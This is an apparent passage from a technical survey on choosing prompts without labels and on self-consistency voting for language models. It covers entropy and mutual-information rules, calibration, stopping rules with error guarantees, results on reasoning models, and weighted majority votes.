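Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, wanted to find good orders for the worked examples in a prompt. Four examples have 24 possible orders, and most of the bad ones led the model to give nearly every input the same label. Their first rule, global entropy, therefore favours prompts whose answers spread evenly over the labels. If s(y) is the share of inputs for which y is the model's top answer, the score is

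global entropy(t) = −Σ s(y) log s(y), summed over the labels y

The method had the model write its own test inputs, so it needed no data beyond the worked examples. On film reviews, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 averaged 66.8% accuracy over all orders of those examples, 81.8% over the orders selected by global entropy and 86.1% over the best orders.

Global entropy resembles the first term of mutual information, but it counts top answers and ignores how probable they are. Suppose a template gives "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two inputs. The top answer is "yes" for the first input and "no" for the second, so global entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. But the model is almost undecided on both inputs, so mutual information is close to zero.

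The second rule from Lu and colleagues, local entropy, chooses the prompt with the highest average entropy per prediction:

local entropy(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ H( P(Y | xᵢ, t) )

They argue that a model that is very confident about every input is probably miscalibrated. Mutual information subtracts local entropy, so it rewards the confidence that local entropy penalizes. Yet local entropy also helped in their experiments, raising the GPT-2 average on film reviews to 76.7%. This may be because the bad orders made the model repeat one label with great confidence, so selecting for high local entropy removed them.

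Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptive In-Context Learning*, derived the opposite rule from compression. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to transmit it, so a good prompt makes the code short. Since the correct answer is unknown, they use the expected length under the model's own probabilities, which is the entropy of the prediction, H(P(Y | x, t)). Their rule, minimum description length, selects the prompt with the lowest entropy for each input.

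They tested it on eight datasets with the same GPT-2 model. Filling the prompt with the examples most similar to each question gave an average accuracy of 58%. Choosing among ten random arrangements of similar examples by lowest entropy raised this to 60%, while choosing by highest entropy lowered it to 51%. In this setting, greater confidence went with higher accuracy, but finding similar examples mattered far more than ranking their arrangements, since random examples for each question scored only 43%.

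Wu and colleagues also used mutual information to choose one set of worked examples for a whole dataset. The chosen sets had an average accuracy of 42.8%, the same as randomly chosen ones. The method clearly failed here, though the model was small and the choice was among sets of examples instead of templates. Mutual information can't choose a prompt for a single input, because the average of one prediction is the prediction itself, so the score is zero for every prompt.

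### Perplexity and provisional labels

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, ignore the answers and look at the prompt. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a filled-in template with K tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/K) × Σₖ log P(tokenₖ | earlier tokens) )

They average this over the inputs and prefer the template with the lowest value. The idea is that familiar wording probably resembles text in the training data, so the model is more likely to handle it well. On a news-sorting task, Meta's open 175-billion-parameter model, OPT, was 40.9% accurate when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when asked for "the most accurate label for this news article".

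The correlation between perplexity and accuracy on that task was −0.77, so familiar prompts did much better. But the correlation was only −0.04 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and slightly positive for film reviews and for spotting offensive tweets. Choosing prompts by perplexity raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 points with Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size.

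The remaining rule uses an ensemble to choose a single prompt. In *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022) run every template on a set of unlabelled inputs and combine the results into one provisional label per input. They then keep the template that matches these labels most often:

score(t) = number of inputs for which the top answer under t equals the provisional label

They tried three ways of making the labels: a majority vote, an average of probabilities and an average of log probabilities. Before combining the templates' outputs, they discarded the less confident templates, measuring confidence by the gap between the two most probable answers.

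On 11 tasks with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, the average template scored 60.7%. Selection scored 63.5% with log averaging and 63.0% with a vote. Log averaging had also done best in Jiang and colleagues' experiments on BERT.

Liao and colleagues list the scores of nine templates on one task. The template with the most matches was also the most accurate on the test set, at 86.3%. A small labelled sample was less useful, because five of the nine templates tied for first on it, including the one that was least accurate on the test set, at 73.3%.

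The quality of provisional labels depends on the templates that produce them. To test this, Liao and colleagues replaced part of the candidate set with deliberately bad templates. Selection still beat the average template by 4.1 points when half the templates were replaced, but by only half a point when 80% were, because bad templates then dominated the labels.

### How the rules relate to mutual information

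Yang and colleagues match each rule to a part of the mutual-information formula.

| Rule | What it selects | Related part of mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Global entropy | Most even spread of top answers | First term, with top answers in place of probabilities |
| Local entropy | Highest average entropy of the predictions | Second term, with the sign reversed |
| Minimum description length | Lowest entropy, for each input separately | Second term, one input at a time |
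| Zero-label selection | Most matches with the provisional labels | Second term, loosely |
| Perplexity | Most familiar wording | None |

The link to zero-label selection takes several approximations. Mutual information rewards a template for a low-entropy prediction, which means a high value of

Σ P(y | x, t) × log P(y | x, t)

Yang and colleagues' zero-label selection uses nearly the same sum, but with the probability inside the logarithm averaged over all templates. This matters when one template leads to a confident answer that no other template supports. Mutual information raises that template's score for the confidence, while zero-label selection lowers it for the disagreement.

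### One test for all the rules

Yang and colleagues prepared 100 templates for each of 13 datasets. They took a few from a public collection, had GPT-3.5 write the rest and corrected those by hand. They ran the templates on ten models with 1.3 billion to 66 billion parameters. Their detailed results are for OPT with 2.7 billion parameters, and the other models mostly showed the same pattern.

They measured macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. A rare label counts as much as a common one, so a template that always makes the model predict the common label scores badly. They then divided the selected template's score by the oracle prompt's score.

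No rule won on every dataset. Global entropy had the best average of the existing rules, at 87.79% of the oracle's F1. Local entropy and perplexity never came first, and on average they did worse than picking a template at random. The local entropy result agrees with the results of Wu and colleagues. Perplexity may have done poorly because the input could appear anywhere in these templates, whereas Gonen and colleagues always put it before the question.

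The ranking of the other rules depended on how evenly the labels were distributed. Global entropy and minimum description length did best on datasets with about equal numbers of each label, with mutual information close behind, but mutual information did best on datasets with uneven labels. Global entropy fell behind on those because it favors prompts that spread answers equally across the labels, even when the correct answers are not spread that way.

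In a third group of datasets, each question had its own set of sentences to choose from, such as possible endings to a story. Global entropy, minimum description length and zero-label selection with log averaging did best on these. Mutual information did poorly, partly because Yang and colleagues followed the original method and used only the first token of each sentence, which several sentences may share.

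The test favored rules that reward balance, because it excluded datasets with very uneven labels. Yang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude them, since a rule that collapses to the common label could look successful there by chance. But the remaining datasets were only mildly uneven. In the most uneven one, with 50%, 41% and 9% of the examples under its three labels, a perfect template would have a global entropy of 1.34 bits against a maximum of 1.58, a far smaller gap than in the earlier spam example.

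### Combining the best parts

Yang and colleagues next changed mutual information in three ways, each borrowed from a competing rule. They used all the tokens of each answer instead of the first, computed the first term from top answers as global entropy does, and chose a template separately for each input as minimum description length does. With all three changes, the template for input x is the one with the highest value of

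global entropy(t) − H( P(Y | x, t) )

This variant reached an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.597 for global entropy and 0.680 for the oracle prompt. It achieved 94.98% of the oracle's score, up from 87.79%.

The improvement requires running all 100 templates on every question, because the template is chosen separately for each input. The same runs could also be used to take a majority vote across templates, but the comparison covers only rules that select a template. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with random subsets of 50 templates, the results of the variants that select for each input varied considerably, and on the datasets with changing answer options these variants did worse than selecting one template for the whole dataset.

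The 94.98% may also be slightly optimistic, because the best variant was picked and scored on the same 13 datasets. Testing it on new datasets would give a fairer estimate.

### Calibration by marginalisation

All these rules except perplexity rely on the model's answer probabilities, which a template can bias towards one answer. Yang and colleagues correct this bias by dividing each probability by its average over the inputs:

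corrected score(y) = P(y | x, t) / ( (1/N) Σᵢ P(y | xᵢ, t) )

They call this calibration by marginalisation because averaging over the inputs sums them out. It needs no extra model runs, since the selection rules already require the same probabilities.

Suppose a template gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one input and 0.7 for another. Without the correction, the model answers "yes" to both. The average prediction is 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no".

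| Input | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.13 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.50 | yes |
| Second | 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.88 | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.50 | no |

With two possible answers, the correction moves the threshold for "yes" from 0.5 to the average probability of "yes", here 0.8. This helps if the template makes "yes" too likely for every input but still ranks the inputs correctly by that probability.

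The correction lowers accuracy when the correct answers really are split unevenly between the labels. In the example above, if both correct answers are "yes", it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Or suppose five of 100 messages are spam, and the model gives "spam" a probability of 0.9 for those five, 0.05 for 50 of the others and 0.2 for the remaining 45. Without the correction, all 100 labels are right. But the average probability of "spam" is 0.16, so the correction labels 45 ordinary messages as spam, and accuracy falls to 55%.

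Someone who knows roughly how common each label is can multiply each label's corrected score by its share. In the example, using a 5% share for spam makes all 100 labels right again. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) also adjusts the assumed label shares to the task, using a few unlabelled queries.

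Earlier methods estimated the bias by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A". Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) show in *Batch Calibration* that this supposedly neutral input can add a bias of its own. If the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question and both are "N/A", the model tends to say that it does, because the two texts match. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, correcting with empty inputs lowered F1 for more than half the templates on seven of the 13 datasets, while calibration by marginalisation raised it for more than half the templates on all 13.

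Zhou and colleagues arrived at almost the same correction as calibration by marginalisation, and tested it on Google's PaLM 2. They keep a running average, so the correction can start before all the inputs have arrived. They also offer a version in which one setting, learned from a few labelled examples, controls how the correction is applied.

Yang and colleagues found that calibrating the answers improved the results of every selection rule. Calibrating only the template scoring made selection worse. The best result came from mutual information over all answer tokens, with calibration of both the template scoring and the answers.

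| Method | F1 | Share of the oracle's F1 without calibration (0.680) | Share of the oracle's F1 with calibration (0.698) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global entropy | 0.597 | 87.79% | not applicable |
| Best variant, no calibration | 0.645 | 94.98% | not applicable |
| Mutual information with calibration | 0.676 | 99.44% | 96.85% |

The 96.85% figure is the better measure of how well the rule selects prompts, because it compares calibrated answers with an oracle prompt whose answers are also calibrated. The 99.44% figure uses an oracle prompt whose answers are not calibrated, so it also includes the improvement from calibration.

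This version also chooses one template for the whole dataset, so it needs less computation than the uncalibrated variant that chooses one for each question. Its results varied least across the subsets of 50 templates. After calibration, choosing the template with the lowest average entropy worked about as well. This makes sense because calibration already evens out the answers, so the first term of mutual information adds little.

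### Choosing prompts from text alone

Later work on label-free prompt selection mostly no longer requires a short list of possible answers or answer probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

In *GLaPE*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2024) score prompts that elicit reasoning chains. For each question, they sample ten answers per prompt and compute the agreement rate. A prompt can produce the same wrong answer every time, so they move each prompt's agreement rate towards those of other prompts that led to the same answer. In their example, two prompts lead to the right answer, 31, with agreement rates of 100% and 70%. Three others lead to 36, with rates of 70%, 40% and 30%. After the adjustment, the highest-scoring of these three falls from 70 to 50, while both prompts with the right answer score above 80.

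The agreement rate plays the same role as the second term of mutual information, since frequent agreement means low entropy. It has no counterpart to the first term, but there is little need for one in arithmetic, because the correct answer changes from question to question and an even spread over answers is uninformative.

Zhang and colleagues used the score to guide a search for better prompts for GPT-3.5 on eight reasoning datasets. Average accuracy was 67.7% with "Let's think step by step", 70.6% with the prompts found using the score, and 70.5% with prompts found by the same kind of search using correct answers. But the score ranked prompts well on only some of the datasets. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.88 on two of them, 0.18 on a set of yes-or-no questions and 0.04 on AQuA, the multiple-choice algebra test. The search using the score still found a better prompt for AQuA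 than the search using correct answers did, which must have been largely luck.

Agreement barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones on the yes-or-no questions, where the average agreement rate was 95.4% for correct answers and 90.6% for wrong ones. On GSM8K, the rates were 82.1% and 49.3%. Newer models can have the same problem. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two families of frontier models on financial questions and found that 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8.

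### Letting a model compare the outputs

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025) uses a language model as the judge. It starts from a basic prompt, and a model writes a new version based on the current outputs. A model then compares the two prompts' outputs and keeps the better prompt, and the cycle repeats.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* extends this to a pool of prompts. Comparing every pair would take a lot of computation, since 50 prompts form 1,225 pairs and each pair needs several questions. The method therefore compares prompts that might still be the best with opponents that might still beat them. It ranks each prompt by how many others it beats more than half the time, and occasionally adds a rewritten version of the top prompt to the pool.

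With Llama-3.3-70B both answering and judging, this method had the highest accuracy of the label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. Its best results included 94.2% on a puzzle about who is lying, compared with 86.1% for the next-best method. But on a task about geometric shapes, it scored 59.8%, below the 65.0% of *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*. When two prompts led to different answers on that task, the judge picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance.

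Replacing the judge with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely fixed the problem. But a judge that can identify the right answer can usually solve the question itself, so the stronger judge is in effect supplying labels. This is still useful if the expensive model judges only a few questions and a cheap model then answers many more.

*UPA* (2026) also relies on comparisons by a model. It searches a tree of prompts in which each branch is a further revision. To choose the final prompt, it fits a statistical model that estimates each prompt's strength from noisy wins and losses, much as chess ratings do for players. It outperformed earlier prompt-search methods on several tasks.

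One can also train the model to depend less on the prompt's wording instead of choosing a prompt. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) runs several templates on each unlabelled input and, if more than half agree, uses their answer as a training label. This is similar to the provisional labels of Liao and colleagues and has the same weakness, because training would reinforce a mistake that most templates share.

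No published test of mutual-information selection appears to cover the leading models of 2025 or 2026, or models that write long reasoning chains before answering. In 2025, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discussed the method as a way to reduce uncertainty from a template's wording, but they relied on the 2022 results. The evidence for the method therefore comes from models no newer than 2022, the largest being the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and mostly from tasks with short answers.

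## How many samples a vote needs and what they add to stronger models

Researchers have tested self-consistency on much newer models than they have tested mutual-information selection on. The gains from self-consistency range from nothing to almost 30 points, partly because a vote settles after a few samples on some questions but needs more than a hundred on others.

### How fast a vote settles

As samples accumulate, a vote approaches the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, work out how quickly this happens. Write p₁ for the probability of the most common answer and p₂ for that of the runner-up. The chance that a vote over n samples returns anything other than the most common answer is at most about

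exp(−n × m), where m = (√p₁ − √p₂)²

They call m the margin. The full formula has a correction term that shrinks as n grows, and the examples here leave it out.

The bound falls to 5% when n × m reaches about 3, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. If the top two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, the margin is 0.27 and the vote needs about 11 samples. If they are 0.5 and 0.3, the margin is 0.025 and the vote needs about 118.

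The formula comes from tracking the leader's advantage over the runner-up. Each sample adds 1 to the advantage with probability p₁, subtracts 1 with probability p₂, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For any number s above 1, the chance that the runner-up has drawn level or gone ahead after n samples is at most

(1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁/s + p₂ × s)ⁿ

This limit is lowest at s = √(p₁/p₂), where the expression in brackets equals 1 − m. Since 1 − m is never more than exp(−m), the chance is at most exp(−n × m). Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) show in *Certified Self-Consistency* that the exact long-run rate is −log(1 − m), which is almost equal to m when the margin is small.

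The number of samples needed depends on more than the difference between the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05 are 20 points apart, just like 0.5 and 0.3, but their margin is 0.076, so they need only about 39 samples, a third as many. The lead fluctuates less because the runner-up appears less often.

The bound is a worst case, and fewer samples are often enough. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a normal approximation puts the error at 5% after about 50 samples, less than half the 118 given by the bound. Feng and colleagues tested the formula on three open models, using school, competition and science questions. The margin predicted how fast the error fell on each question, with correlations between 0.86 and 1.00. The error fell 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the margin alone implies.

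### From one question to a dataset

On a single question, doubling the number of samples squares the bound on the error, so 5% becomes 0.25%. The average error over a whole dataset falls much more slowly, because it soon comes almost entirely from the questions with the smallest margins.

After n samples, the vote has settled most questions whose margin is well above 1/n, while those with much smaller margins are still close to a coin toss between the top two answers. The remaining error is therefore roughly proportional to the share of questions with a margin below 1/n. For near-ties, the margin is proportional to the square of the gap between p₁ and p₂. If the gaps are spread evenly near zero, that share and the remaining error both follow a power law, falling in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the remaining error then takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred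 times as many.

Feng and colleagues proved this for several idealised families of datasets and also found power laws in real results on free-response questions. Accuracy still levels off below 100% if the model's most common answer to some questions is wrong. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy often did not rise steadily. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that when small models answer hard science questions, voting lowers expected accuracy on most of the questions.

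Giving every question the same number of samples is wasteful. If the margins were known in advance, the best plan would give (1/m) × log(m/λ) samples to each question whose margin m is above a cut-off λ, and none to the rest. The budget determines λ. With the same spread of margins, the error would then fall roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so four times as many samples would cut it to about a quarter. Nobody knows the margins in advance, but the votes already cast give a rough estimate.

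### When to stop sampling

Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks the votes after each sample. It takes the counts of the two leading answers, n₁ and n₂, and calculates the probability that the runner-up is really the more common of the two:

P(p₁ < p₂) = area below ½ under a Beta(n₁ + 1, n₂ + 1) curve

The curve shows how likely each value of the leader's long-run share of the top-two votes is, given the counts so far and assuming that every share was equally likely at the start. Sampling stops when the probability that this share is under half drops below a chosen threshold, or when the number of samples reaches a maximum. With a threshold of 5%, it stops after four votes to none (3.1%), six to one (3.5%) or eight to two (3.3%).

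The overall error rate can exceed the threshold, because the rule checks after every sample and each check is another chance to stop by mistake. If two answers are almost equally likely and no others occur, the first four samples all give the less common one about 6% of the time, which is already above the threshold. In practice the rule works well. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) cites up to a 7.9-fold reduction in samples, with a loss of less than 0.1% in accuracy.

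Early-stopping self-consistency, from Li and colleagues (2024), draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree or when it reaches a maximum number of samples. Suppose each batch has five samples and the maximum is 40. If the model gives its top answer 90% of the time, the first batch is unanimous 59% of the time. If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, all eight batches are split about three times in four, so the rule usually saves no samples. It also has no error guarantee. Feng and colleagues point out that it returns the answer from the unanimous batch, even if another answer has more votes overall.

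Neither rule allows the user to fix the total cost in advance. Feng and colleagues' own method, Blend-ASC, starts from a total budget of T samples for a whole set of questions and decides after each sample which question gets the next one. It ranks the questions from least to most settled in two ways. The ranking R₁ uses the probability from Adaptive-Consistency. The ranking R₂ uses a stricter score, PPR-1v1, based on the height of the same curve at ½. After t samples, the next one goes to the question with the lowest value of

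(1 − t/T) × R₁ + (t/T) × R₂

The method begins with the first ranking and gradually moves to the second. If PPR-1v1 were used as a stopping rule with two possible answers and a 5% error limit, it would require eight unanimous votes instead of four. This wastes samples early on, but Feng and colleagues prove that the rule is as efficient as possible when the target error is very small. Their proof does not cover the blend, which has only experimental support.

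The table shows the average number of samples per question that each method needed to match a 64-sample vote. The Adaptive-Consistency column gives results for a version that Feng and colleagues adapted to a fixed budget.

| Test and model | Adaptive-Consistency, temperature 0.8 | Blend-ASC, temperature 0.8 | Adaptive-Consistency, temperature 1.0 | Blend-ASC, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
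| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 13 | 11 | 21 | 16 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 14 | 31 | 20 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.2-3B | 33 | 26 | 49 | 49 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-32B | 13 | 8 | 30 | 21 |

Feng and colleagues report that Blend-ASC uses 6.8 times fewer samples on average at a temperature of 0.8 and 3.1 times fewer at 1.0, but they calculated the two figures differently. The 6.8 is the average of the six ratios, while the 3.1 comes from dividing the total numbers of samples. Dividing totals at both temperatures gives 5.3 and 3.1, and averaging ratios gives 6.8 and 4.4. Most of the saving comes from adapting the number of samples to each question, since Adaptive-Consistency, which also does this, already uses 4.4 times fewer samples in total at 0.8.

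These figures also cover only questions where the model's most common answer was right. Users cannot identify these questions beforehand, and on the others a more efficient rule reaches the wrong answer with fewer samples.

### Stopping with a guarantee

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, limits the error and works like a pair of bets. Before each new sample, the program notes the leading answer and the runner-up. Both bets win if the sample gives the leader. The first loses if it gives the runner-up, and the second loses if it gives any answer outside the top two.

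Suppose a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the model is no more likely to give the leader than the runner-up, the first bet is fair at best. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a bet ever multiplies its stake by 20 is at most 5%, however long it runs. Growth that large is good evidence that the model is more likely to give the leader. The method itself adjusts the size of the bets to the votes so far, and sampling stops when both bets have grown enough.

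The user chooses an error limit ε, and the probability of stopping on an answer that is not the model's most common one is then at most ε. Checking after every sample does not weaken this guarantee, as it does for Adaptive-Consistency. But it says nothing about whether the answer is correct. The website of *Certified Self-Consistency* gives the approximate number of samples as

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × log(1/ε)

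For a 5% limit, this is about 13 samples when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, and about 120 when they are 0.5 and 0.3. These numbers are close to those from the margin formula, although the certificate can be used without knowing the probabilities.

The second bet can make the certificate too demanding. Suppose the leader has probability 0.3 and seven other answers have 0.1 each. The leader is three times as common as any rival, but the six answers outside the top two add up to 0.6, so the bet will tend to lose and sampling may continue until the budget runs out. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan describe a version that eases the problem by comparing the leader with several runners-up separately.

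*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its rule compares the leading candidate with its closest rival and separately bounds the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared. With a 5% overall error limit, 40 samples are enough to rule out an unseen answer with a probability above about 14%. The expected number of samples no longer depends on how many answers are possible. However, the user must name the answer to certify before sampling begins, for example from a separate trial run.

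All these guarantees assume independent samples. To save computation, a system may generate the start of one reasoning chain and sample several continuations from it. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that such samples are correlated because they share a beginning. If that beginning contains a misreading of the question, every continuation may reach the same wrong answer, and the certificate would apply only to that beginning, not to the answer the model usually gives.

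### Gains on reasoning models

The models in the 2022 experiments wrote short chains of reasoning in the style of the worked examples. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains, in which the model may check a step or abandon an approach. This could leave few errors for voting to correct.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports results with and without voting on AIME 2024, a 30-problem US school mathematics competition. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested its reasoning model R1, two older models without long reasoning, and six smaller open models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Each vote in the first eight rows used 64 samples. The last column is calculated from the other two.

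| Model | One sample (accuracy in %) | Vote (accuracy in %) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 56% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 39% |
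| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 34% |

Voting helped every model, most of all those that answered correctly about half the time. A vote over samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama was as accurate as a single answer from the 671-billion-parameter R1. GPT-4o gained little because, much like the weakest models of 2022, it was rarely right. Each problem on this test is worth 3.3 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

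With R1, at least one of 64 samples was right on 90.0% of the problems, and the vote was right on 86.7%, a difference of one problem in 30.

Harder competitions left more room for improvement. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a 64-sample vote raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model in the table from 53.9% to 67.0% on AIME 2025, and from 36.5% to 50.1% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

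### Benchmarks near their ceiling

Loo argues that self-consistency has become wasteful for strong models. Loo tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 samples per question. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The larger model, Pro, improved on MATH-500, which has competition-style problems, from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Token use rose almost in proportion to the number of samples.

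Flash-Lite answered only 250 HotpotQA questions, so its gain of 0.4 points amounts to one question. Pro had little room to improve because its error rate was already 2%, but the method cut that to 0.4%. This removed four fifths of its errors, a larger share than for any model in the AIME table.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo concludes that extra samples add noise and can make the results worse. But in this study a second model read all the reasoning chains and chose the most consistent answer, so the result is not evidence that a plain vote gets worse. Universal self-consistency, which works in much the same way, also became less accurate on GSM8K with more samples. Flash-Lite's drop may have occurred because the second model handled the longer input poorly, or by chance.

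Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, counted votes over five samples per question on 1,037 questions from US law school admission tests. GPT-5 got 98.8% of them right with a single answer, so voting could correct only about a dozen errors. Two small reasoning models that were right about 60% of the time gained 3.9 to 4.9 points from voting.

The clearest evidence comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), which covers five benchmarks with eight samples per question. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models that answered without long reasoning. It removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. The gain was smaller for the reasoning models because they started at about 96% accuracy, compared with about 86% for the others.

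Reasoning models gained more from voting on the two harder tests, with an average of 9.2 points against 4.7 without reasoning on a set of AIME problems, and 5.3 against 3.5 on GPQA Diamond. On the other two benchmarks, the models without reasoning gained more. So there is no sign that reasoning has made voting obsolete, at least for these open models, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Althoubi also found that a reasoning model's wrong answers are more likely to coincide, which makes them harder to outvote, but this matters on fewer questions.

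### A test on four commercial models

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) compared one, five and 20 samples on 100 school math problems from GSM8K. Mehta also tested whether the written reasoning affected the answer by having the model answer again without any explanation. If the two answers differed, the reasoning counted as faithful, on the grounds that writing it out had changed the answer.

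| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples (%) | Share of chains counted as faithful with 1, 5 and 20 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78, 90, 86 | 54, 51, 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78, 74.3, 74.3 | 27, 89, 66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98, 99, 98 | 44, 48, 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81, 86, 83 | 26, 21, 22 |

Of the eight changes in accuracy, only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant (p = 0.031). If voting had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. Chance could easily explain the fall in Claude's accuracy (p = 0.58), so it is weak support for Mehta's warning that voting can harm this model.

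The single-sample scores are also surprisingly low. PaLM 2-L scored 85.7% on GSM8K in 2023, so 78% for two leading models from late 2025 points to a problem with the test. Mehta limited each output to 1,024 tokens, and when the scoring program found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the text. A solution cut off halfway would then count as wrong. In one of Mehta's examples, someone who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes, and three of five samples give $12 instead of $10. Mehta attributes this to rounding, but 12 is the hourly wage, so the program may have picked up the wrong number.

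A more basic problem with the faithfulness results is that drawing more chains should not change the expected value of the average score. The study samples every chain from the same prompt at the same temperature, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so a larger sample makes the average more precise. Voting cannot affect the chains either, because it takes place after the model has written them.

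Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several chains and begins to doubt correct answers, but the chains are sampled independently, and the model can't see the others while writing one. The jump from 27% to 89% more likely reflects a difference between the runs. Misread answers could explain both Claude's lower accuracy and its higher faithfulness, because a wrongly extracted number counts as an error and also differs from the direct answer, which counts as faithful. This is a general weakness of the measure, which scores any chain as faithful if it turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one.

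### What the tokens buy

An eight-sample vote uses about eight times as many output tokens as one answer, and reasoning can make each answer long. In Althoubi's experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote about 16,000 tokens per AIME problem with reasoning switched on, so eight samples would take about 128,000 tokens per problem.

DeepSeek argues that using tokens for one long chain of reasoning improves accuracy more than splitting them among many short ones, because independent samples cannot build on one another. On 366 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a vote over 16 samples barely improved its score, though it used more tokens in total than R1. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to chain length alone.

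Althoubi's experiments allow a fairer comparison, because the two Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on used 4.5 times as many tokens and raised single-sample accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while voting over eight samples with reasoning off used eight times as many and gained 4.6 points. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% with one long chain of about 5,250 tokens and 89.4% with a vote over eight short chains totaling about 9,600. If a model can run with or without reasoning, it makes sense to turn reasoning on before adding a vote. Voting over eight samples with reasoning on gained another 2.8 points on average, again for eight times the tokens.

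Stopping rules reduce computation, though probably by a smaller percentage than they reduce the number of samples, because they take most of their samples on hard questions, which also have the longest chains. R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easier competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A rule that checks after every sample also has to wait for each chain to finish, whereas a fixed vote can generate all its chains at once. Drawing samples in small batches is a compromise, and spreading them over many questions, as Blend-ASC does, lets the system work on other questions while it waits.

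## Giving some samples more weight than others

An equal vote uses only the final answer of each reasoning chain. If a program can identify which chains are more likely to be right, giving them more weight should improve the result. In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted chains by their probability, but this did no better than an equal vote. Later researchers have tried other signals, mostly on reasoning models.

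### The ideal weight

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Voter i is right with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. If A is right, each vote for A had probability pᵢ and each vote for B had probability 1 − pᵢ. If B is right, the two swap places. Dividing the probability of all the votes in the first case by their probability in the second gives the odds on A:

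odds on A = (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over voters for A) / (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over voters for B)

Logarithms turn the products into sums, so A is the better choice if its voters have the larger total of

wᵢ = log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982.

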